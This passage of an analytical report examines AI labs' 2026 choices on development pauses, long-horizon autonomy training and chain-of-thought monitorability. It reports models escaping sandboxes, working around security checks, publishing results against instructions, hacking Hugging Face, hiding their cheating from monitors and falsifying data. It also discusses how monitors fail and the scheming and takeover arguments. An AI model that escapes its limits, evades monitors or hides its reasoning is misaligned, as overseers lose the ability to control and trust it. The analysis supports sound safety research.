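Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is too short to matter much. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits would total 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and wants the company to stop altogether.

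Häggström's sum is generous to Anthropic, as he acknowledges, because it assumes the lab makes no progress during the waits. In the formula above, a 14-day wait delays each cycle by 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If he is right about the six generations, the 14-day wait Amodei adopted would cause a total delay of 42 days if each new model doubled the speed of research and 76 days if each made it ten times as fast. The 75-day wait Amodei proposed to lawmakers would cause delays of 225 and 405 days.

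A 14-day wait is therefore far too short to be a useful delay, even if there were twenty generations to go. A better defence, close to Amodei's own, is that the wait gives people time to examine each model before it helps to build another. If a lab has prepared its tests in advance, two weeks might be enough to find an obvious problem, such as a model that attacks its test environment.

The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone is unlikely to be enough for the harder questions. METR needed 78 days at Anthropic to form an uncertain view about research speed alone. Auditing a model for hidden goals could easily take as long, especially if the model can tell when people are testing it.

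The larger weakness is that the wait ends after 14 days, whatever anyone has found. Anthropic did better with its pretraining delay, whose length depends on the state of the safety work. The company could put a similar condition on the wait, letting a new model start on capability research only after a named group has finished a fixed set of tests and reported the results. By the arithmetic above, even a 75-day wait would add only about five weeks to a cycle at the current pace of research.

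## Deciding how far to train models to work unsupervised

A model can take over research work only if it can stay on a task for hours without a person checking each step. To automate its research, a lab therefore has to train this long-horizon autonomy. Customers want the same ability for ordinary jobs, such as moving a company's records from one software system to another.

Models gain some of the skill to work unsupervised from pretraining, but much of their ability to keep working on long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, where research leaders choose how long the tasks are, what the graders reward, how the model keeps notes and which tools it can use. Each of these choices can also teach a model to carry on past a limit.

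### How training produces persistence

Engineers start by making the training tasks longer, up to a software job that would take a skilled person a day. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Models succeed at long tasks by noticing that something has failed and trying another way, and long training tasks strengthen this habit. In a software job, the model should work around most obstacles, such as a broken test or a missing file. A permission that someone withheld on purpose can look much the same to the model, because it also keeps the model from finishing the job.

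Graders on long tasks usually check only the finished work because nobody can judge thousands of intermediate steps. Training then strengthens everything the model did in a successful attempt, including any step that broke a rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model breaks a rule in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time because breaking the rule makes the task easier, while attempts that follow the rule succeed 30% of the time. If the lab trains the next version to behave like the successful attempts, that version will break the rule about 18% of the time. After four such rounds, the model will break the rule 64% of the time, although nobody meant to reward rule-breaking.

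The lab can have the grader fail any attempt that broke the rule, but in this example the grader has to catch more than half of these attempts to reverse the trend. The ones it misses still earn the reward, so training favours rule-breaking that the grader can't detect. The lab can also reward good intermediate steps, but somebody has to decide which steps are good, which is slow and limits the model to approaches the engineers thought of.

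The model also needs a form of memory, because it can read only a limited amount of text at a time. On a long job it writes notes about its progress and works from them. It retains an instruction from the first hour, such as a ban on emailing customers, only if it includes the instruction in its notes. Rewarding the model for finished work encourages it to write notes that help it finish, and recording a prohibition rarely helps.

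Tools determine how much harm these habits can do. A stubborn model that can only write text has little effect. If it has a command line, a browser and accounts, the same stubbornness can lead it to delete files, take over other people's machines or publish things.

Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to take an unwanted action. The table shows the chance of at least one such action during a task, assuming every step carries the same small risk.

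| Rate of unwanted actions | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 steps | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a lab makes tasks ten times as long, the risk per step has to fall about tenfold to keep the risk per task the same. Users who can't hand over a single task of 10,000 steps may instead hand over a hundred tasks of 100 steps, which involve just as many actions, but then a person looks at the results a hundred times instead of once. Assuming equal risk at every step may also understate the risk of long tasks, since a model may become more likely to forget its instructions as it goes on.

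### Whether long tasks produce long-term goals

So far the model has only overstepped in finishing a job that someone gave it. A more serious worry is that training on long tasks will give a model goals of its own that reach well beyond any job. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interruptions, so a competent model with one would have a reason to resist its developers.

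Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks this is possible but not what people should expect by default. He explained why in a June 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He accepts that developers could easily train a model to deceive them by accident, by rewarding answers that only look good. But he doesn't expect anyone to run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a year, and put the likely limit at "a week or a month at most". A model trained this way should learn to get a high score by the end of the task, cheating if necessary, and taking over the world wouldn't help it do that on a task that short.

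In his summary of the episode, Wiblin, the interviewer, gives the limit as "a week at most" for now. Shah was less definite, and the difference matters because his argument gets weaker as tasks get longer.

Ajeya Cotra made the opposing case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a lab using human feedback to train one model on a wide range of difficult tasks. Because human raters make mistakes, the model that scores best is the one that learns what they will reward, which sometimes means deceiving them. Once many copies of this model are deployed, they could secure their reward permanently by taking control from the people who assign it. On this argument, even a model that cares only about reward has a reason to seek power if it still cares about reward after the task ends.

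Joe Carlsmith examined that last condition in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls the span over which training directly rewards or punishes a model's choices the "episode". Training gives a model no direct reason to care about anything after the episode, but it may not stop the model from caring either. For instance, a model may learn the goal of writing better code with no time limit. Training pushes against such a goal only when pursuing it lowers the model's score within the episode. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a model that fakes good behaviour to gain power later.

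The disagreement is about whether a goal that a model picks up on week-long tasks extends beyond the end of the task. Shah concedes that he has no argument to rule this out. Before committing to longer tasks, a lab could get some evidence by training copies of a small model on tasks of an hour, a day and a week, then giving each copy chances to lose a few points now for an advantage that arrives only after the task is over. If copies trained on longer tasks were more willing to wait, or if the hour-long copy was willing to wait at all, that would be evidence against Shah's prediction. Small models may be too weak to plan that far ahead, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one.

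Labs could also undermine Shah's assumption without deciding to. If a model keeps its notes from one task to the next, and later tasks go better because of what it did in earlier ones, the whole series is in effect one training episode. Whoever approves that kind of memory is lengthening the episode, perhaps from days to months.

Even if Shah is right, a model that will do almost anything for a high score at the end of the week can do a lot of damage before then.

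### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when a limited group of staff used it for other work.

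In one internal test, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox was meant to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a way out, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

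OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of them while another company, Prime Intellect, was testing it on the contest. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't take it back, and it couldn't have taken back a customer's private data either.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. A better memory for instructions might have prevented the GitHub upload, where the model may have lost track of which instruction came first, but it would not have helped here because the model had recognized the limit and disregarded it.

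OpenAI's tests before internal use had not caught either kind of failure. Its controls checked actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But over a long job, steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

The company paused access to the model and changed several things before restoring it:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in later use.
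- It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks got longer. After it trained the model specifically to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, not just the latest action, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done and where the monitor had stepped in.

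OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the minor cases, the model logged in to other machines its user was running and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it could, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

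Starting with a small group of staff let OpenAI find the problems before any customer did. But the company published no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model misbehaved or what share of cases the monitor catches. The replay used the failures that had prompted the safeguards, so it is a poor guide to new kinds of failure. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, even though the user is the person who most wants the job finished.

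The finding about instructions is probably the most useful part of the account for a research leader. OpenAI trained a model to persist, found during use that it forgot its instructions, and then found that training could improve its memory for them. If OpenAI had looked for this problem as it lengthened the tasks, it might have found this remedy before staff started using the model.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

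On 20 July, OpenAI also found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to its August technical report on the attack. The long-horizon post doesn't mention this. The agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test. They had none of the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

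Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI first said the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. It also found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved.

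Both explanations fit Shah's prediction of a model that pursues a high score, and neither requires a long-term goal. The attack is weak evidence about long training tasks, because OpenAI had left out the guardrails and was testing the models' ability to hack. But it shows that agents can seriously harm outsiders without having any goal beyond a good test result.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in the following months.

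| When (2026) | Lab | What it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | Job by job, after review |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August, after smaller test runs |
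| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber evaluations | RL environments after several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest |

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers couldn't proceed until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting in August for the company to upgrade their environments. The strictest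 controls applied to Astra, although Help Net Security had earlier quoted OpenAI as saying that Astra played no part in the attack.

Anthropic announced its pause of higher-risk environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It later delayed pretraining too, but according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

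The September pause is the most instructive, because OpenAI had by then removed live internet access from frontier training and built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web in which models can still learn to search, browse and use applications. On 20 September a model escaped from the offline world by exploiting a network misconfiguration. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days, and both before and after restarting, it had teams of its strongest models attack its defences. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on, and ways for isolated agents to communicate.

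On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* made the offline approach a public rule, which the company repeated on 18 November. Frontier models will train without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would look like. The isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. After the July attack, OpenAI had kept some connections for logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, which the company says it has since addressed. OpenAI can now stop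 a research job's further output within 35 seconds of the order, according to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report.

Most of these measures change where a model runs and who watches it. OpenAI has also extended its alignment training, but neither company has announced shorter training tasks. A model that is persistent offline will still be persistent when a customer gives it a browser.

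### Long-range autonomy in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's main safety policy did not cover the decision to train for persistence. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which have levels that trigger safeguards, and research categories, which don't. Long-range autonomy was a research category, so a model could learn to work alone for a month without triggering any requirement. Autonomy counted only when it contributed to a capability in a tracked category. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity partly because it can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step.

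OpenAI does not appear to have reclassified long-range autonomy since. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes tiers for loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework to cover training and better account for future models.

To be tracked under the framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Events in 2026 strengthened the case for tracking on most of these criteria. OpenAI has seen real failures and built evaluations from them, and it couldn't undo the GitHub upload. The case is weakest on severity, which the framework defines as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing OpenAI's agents did came close to that.

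### What a research leader could have chosen earlier

A lab could cap the length of its training tasks and raise the cap only on evidence. The table of risks per step suggests that the lab should show the rate of unwanted actions has fallen about tenfold before it makes tasks ten times as long. The cap would have to be low to matter, since the model that published its results on GitHub needed only an hour to get out. It would also have to cover groups of agents, because 1,200 agents working for two hours each put in 100 days of work in total.

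A lab that adopts a cap gives up whatever long tasks would have made possible, which for OpenAI might have included the Erdős result. A cap would also slow the automation of AI research, though a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development might count this as a benefit. The best argument against a cap is that users can get around it by restarting a model every hour with its own notes, getting day-long work out of a model whose safety training covered only an hour.

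Tighter limits on tools would have addressed the worst incidents more directly. OpenAI now says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation, which suggests it could have trained without it before July. It would have had to build an offline substitute first, and its researchers would have lost some freedom. An OpenAI security engineer said in September that training depends on many resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

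Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought full separation would be much more burdensome. InfoCom reports his view that a lab would in effect have to move its research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, and that the benefit might not justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's less drastic version left its staff where they were, but the company used hundreds of billions of tokens in one round of attacks on its own defences and has reserved substantial computing power to keep attacking them.

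A lab could also train a model to remember its instructions at each task length before training it on longer tasks. It would have to work in stages, because it can't test whether a model would remember an instruction for a day if the model gives up after 20 minutes. The lab might train on one-hour tasks, give the model a few restrictions at the start of each, check at the end whether it kept to them, and move on to four-hour tasks only when it did. This takes time, and it may produce a model that stops to ask more often than users like. It is still the easiest of these options to get approved, because a model that remembers its instructions is also better at long tasks. That also makes it capability work, and a lab that counted only the safety gain would underestimate how much autonomy it was building. The training also doesn't address the problem of a model that remembers a restriction and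 ignores it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to avoid building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts attach estimates of uncertainty to their outputs. Training rewards good explanations, so the system gets no practice at acting in the world or pleasing the person who asked. The paper suggests using it for scientific research and as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would cause harm.

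A lab that chose only this design would lose most of its market for agents, and nobody has shown that the design works at the scale of frontier models. It may also be less safe than it looks, because someone could turn a very good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The guardrail is a more realistic research priority for a lab that already sells agents, since the lab could build one without withdrawing any product.

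Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, chose a position between these in November 2025. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it would pursue very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and avoid unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy. He didn't set a maximum task length or name any forbidden tools, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping to this limit. Its MAI-2 Base model has a perplexity score close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a lab can state such a limit and still keep up in pretraining.

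### The reply that users want autonomy

People inside labs can defend training models to work unsupervised by saying that customers want agents that work alone, and there is good evidence that they do. OpenAI built its offline world partly because many of its recent models power agents, such as Dots, that browse the web and operate applications for people. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will tend to beat systems that only advise, because they are more useful and can learn from what they do. This is a strong argument against building only non-agentic systems.

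The benefit to customers is a much weaker argument against the milder limits. A customer who hands over a job wants it finished within the limits they set, and doesn't want the model to publish private results. Suppose a model does a job in 16 hours that would take a person two weeks, and someone has to approve its plan every two hours. Seven approvals at five minutes each take 35 minutes, so the customer keeps almost all of the benefit. The main drawbacks are that work stops overnight if nobody is awake to approve it, and that people who approve many plans soon stop reading them.

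Pressure to remove checks on unsupervised models can start before a product has any customers. OpenAI made the first version of its long-horizon monitor deliberately cautious. The people it interrupted all worked at OpenAI, and the company has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

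## Choosing training methods that keep model reasoning readable

OpenAI's monitors can stop an agent in the middle of a long task partly because they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. This reasoning often reveals a plan to break a rule. Several common training methods make it less revealing, and some of them also make a model cheaper to run or better at its tasks.

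### Why written reasoning can reveal intent

A language model computes each piece of its output by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and each pass can do only a limited amount of computation. On harder problems, the model does one step, writes down the result and reads it back in before the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to writing out the working in mathematics. If a task is too hard for a single pass, some of the thinking has to go through the text, where a person or another model can read it.

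In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that a model needs to complete a task from reasoning that only justifies a choice it could have made without writing anything. When they made harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models needed a lot of help to evade a monitor.

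The company's researchers later proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without producing readable text. A model with greater depth can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in its text. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked out a specific way to calculate this depth in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*.

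A model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be complete or honest, because training rewards the model for its answers and actions, and the reasoning only has to help produce them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats this chain of thought as one of the model's intermediate computations, which happens to be in human language. The chain of thought helps an overseer when the model needs to write down the same things the overseer needs to know. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, safety researcher Tomek Korbak said people had been "lucky" to end up with models that reason in natural language.

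### What a monitor gains by reading it

In March 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker published the experiment that most later work starts from. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat by making the tests pass without doing the work. The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to detect the cheating. GPT-4o caught 95% of it when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. Access to the reasoning helped because the cheating model often stated its plans there explicitly, in phrases like "Let's hack".

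The researchers then used the monitor in training to penalize the model for thoughts about cheating. With a light penalty, the model cheated less and did more of the work properly. With heavier training, it stopped writing down its intentions and kept cheating at a significant rate. Since nobody can easily tell when a model has gone from cheating less to hiding its intentions, the team suggested that labs may have to accept a "monitorability tax", leaving the reasoning alone and giving up the improvement.

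The tax is hard to defend in a budget meeting, because the penalty seems to work at first.

OpenAI later built a set of tests for monitorability, described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and in a paper by Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some tests plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the finished work has some property, such as cheating. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

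In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia's account of the research, a lab can sometimes use a smaller model that reasons at length in place of a stronger model that reasons briefly and get equal performance. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run.

Written reasoning has also helped after an accident. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways for investigators to piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

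### Training choices that wear it away

A lab can make a model's reasoning less readable without grading it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its final output can also make the word rarer in its reasoning, even when no grader sees that reasoning. The same network writes both texts, so a habit it learns for one can spread to the other. A lab that rewards tidy, inoffensive answers may therefore make the reasoning tidy and inoffensive too. Training a model on hand-picked examples of neat reasoning may have the same effect.

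Reinforcement learning with a faulty grader does more damage. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks, using a correct reward for one copy of each model and a wrong one for the other. One task set a word limit, but the wrong reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model wrote code, and the wrong reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others. None of the rewards depended on the reasoning.

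The copies with the wrong reward learned to follow it 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the correctly trained copies. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. The models still reasoned about the instructions, such as how to stay within the word limit, but then wrote answers up to three times too long.

Yan and Hewitt's rewards contradicted the instructions every time, which is cruder than the flaws in a real lab's graders. But their result shows that a model can stop explaining itself honestly even when nobody punishes it for being honest. This gives research leads a reason besides performance to spend money on better graders.

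*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning damages a model's chain of thought. One explanation is that the harm depends on whether training rewards reasoning that conflicts with the reasoning the model needs to do well. Rewarding innocent-looking reasoning creates this conflict if the model earns more reward by cheating, but rewarding clear working on a maths problem does not.

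Compressing a model's reasoning is another hazard, and probably the easiest to approve by accident, because shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper and faster to use. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

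They also tried to recover the lost score by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The model makes several attempts at each question, and an attempt gets a higher reward if its output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

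In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues used a small model that they had trained to hide its cheating. The reasoning monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the repair and 37% afterwards, with few false alarms, and the model cheated much less often. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. But the method does train the reasoning directly, and they accept that no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to manipulate what it writes.

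Yan and Hewitt instead asked a language model to infer from the training attempts what the grader was actually rewarding, then added that description to the prompt. Models trained this way discussed the faulty reward openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other kinds of training on models of 4 to 24 billion parameters. These are promising projects for a lab to fund, but all of them used open models well behind the frontier.

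### Reasoning that never becomes text

Labs can also let a model reason without writing out its steps. In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers instead of turning them into words. Meta researchers demonstrated this in December 2024 with a system called Coconut. They used GPT-2, a small and old model, and fed the output of its last layer back in as the next input. They trained it in stages, replacing a few more written steps with numerical ones each time.

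On a test of planning through a web of logical statements, Coconut answered 97% of questions correctly, against 77.5% for the version that reasoned in words, and generated about 14 tokens instead of 49. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34% against 43%. At that point, a lab could see latent reasoning as interesting but of little practical use.

Later researchers moved the loop inside the model. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Its maths scores rose as it looped more. That autumn, ByteDance researchers released Ouro, a pair of small looped models that they reported could match standard models several times their size.

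In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design, known as recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn writes that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The design is also commercially attractive because hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy. Astra still writes a chain of thought, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that it can think for longer before each token.

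Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler said OpenAI seemed to have violated one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and he and colleagues said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other labs taking the technique further.

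*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares explicit with latent reasoning and concludes that monitorability depends less on the form of the reasoning than on the structure of the task and access to the model's internals. An overseer with that access can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the model's internal numbers. Labs can do this with their own models, but their customers and most outside investigators can't. A probe also has to be trained to find something specific, whereas someone reading text can notice a problem that nobody had thought of.

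### What labs agreed to, and where they slipped

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked frontier developers to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Pachocki, co-wrote the paper (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*). Competitors rarely agree this broadly about a research choice, but the agreement was modest, because a lab that considers monitorability and then gives it up has still done what the paper recommends.

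The labs began to report on monitorability in the documents they publish with new models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also addressed the subject on behalf of the industry. The most specific practice the labs adopted was to hide a model's reasoning from graders, so that training never rewards or punishes that reasoning.

Labs have broken this rule by mistake more than once. OpenAI scanned its past training runs with a system it built to detect such errors and found that some graders had access to the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI compared graders that had access to the reasoning with graders that did not, tracked its monitorability score through training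 and concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. He still worried that frontier training runs are so large that even a grader barely influenced by the reasoning could matter. In a hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, if the reasoning changed 1% of the scores in the affected 1.5% of the run, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens of training against the model's thoughts. He put the chance that this had taught the models to leave out worrying things, such as a wish for power, at about 3%. OpenAI's monitorability score might not have detected it.

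Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents, a smaller error late in the training of Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication over Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing the earlier error.

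So a lab needs both a rule against grading the reasoning and software that checks every grader's inputs before a run begins, since the people writing graders have no reason to look for this problem. The check should add very little to the cost of the training run.

### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" in a study of how well models can control it. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with previous models. The tests mostly compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

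| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without writing (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate failures that a reasoning monitor catches, after orders to escape notice (OpenAI) | Not given | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

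The first two rows cover instructions such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can follow them has more control over its reasoning, and could perhaps use that control to mislead an overseer. The third row measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought. Astra's figure is almost nine times Sol's, although AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

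Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol without any instruction to hide, mainly because its reasoning was more often short or empty. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything did worse.

When OpenAI asked Astra to solve a hard maths problem secretly while doing other work, a monitor that could see everything always noticed, because Astra could not hide thinking that it needed to write down. The danger is that models need to write down less and less of their thinking. A problem that forced an earlier model to write may no longer force Astra to.

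OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested it was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra is harder to monitor, though, so the monitor may have missed more of its violations. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be about half as good at catching Astra's violations as Sol's. That seems unlikely, but weaker monitoring could explain part of the difference. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stronger evidence with a test that didn't depend on reading the reasoning. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo still thought the low rate was weak evidence of Astra's alignment, because Astra often wrote that it suspected a test.

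OpenAI has been careful about what caused the increase in control. It was fairly confident that graders had not read Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that the new architecture was not the cause. It noticed that control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-authored by Korbak, reports that lower perplexity and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The paper describes these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

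Pachocki was therefore partly right that monitoring would get harder for reasons other than architecture, and his critics were right to worry about architecture. A lab that decides to pretrain a stronger model is also making a decision that affects how readable the model's reasoning will be, even if it changes nothing else.

One weakness of the proxies is that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that models are aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

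### The doubt that reasoning was ever faithful

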